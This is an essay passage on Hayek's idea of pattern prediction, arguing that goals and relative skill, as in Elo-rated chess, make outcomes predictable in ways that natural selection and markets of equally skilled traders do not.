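"Kasparov will win" has the logical form of one of Hayek's pattern predictions. Hayek thought nobody could predict the result of the ball game in his example, but he specified players of about equal skill. When ratings are equal, the Elo formula gives each side an expected score of 0.5, which doesn't help in choosing a winner. If one side were rated 800 points higher, a spectator could predict the result without knowing any more about the players' bodies.

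When a player tires or the ball bounces badly, the stronger side usually adjusts and finds another way to score. Most of the details that Hayek thought a scientist would need therefore no longer affect the result, and the scientist needs a few facts about goals and relative skill instead. This adjustment is the negative feedback that Hayek used to explain purposive behavior, with a particular goal specified and a measure of skill added.

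Natural selection is an intermediate case. Yudkowsky calls it an optimization process, his term for anything that steers toward certain results. He notes, much as Hayek did, that nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism. But selection has no plan, so it can't accept a loss now for a gain later as a chess player can, and a biologist has less reason to expect it to reach any particular result.

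Outcomes are even harder to predict in markets, because markets contain many agents whose goals conflict. An observer may know that every coffee trader is trying to buy low and sell high. But if the traders are about equally skilled, each one's corrections work against the others', and the observer can't tell from their goals who will make money or what coffee will cost next month.
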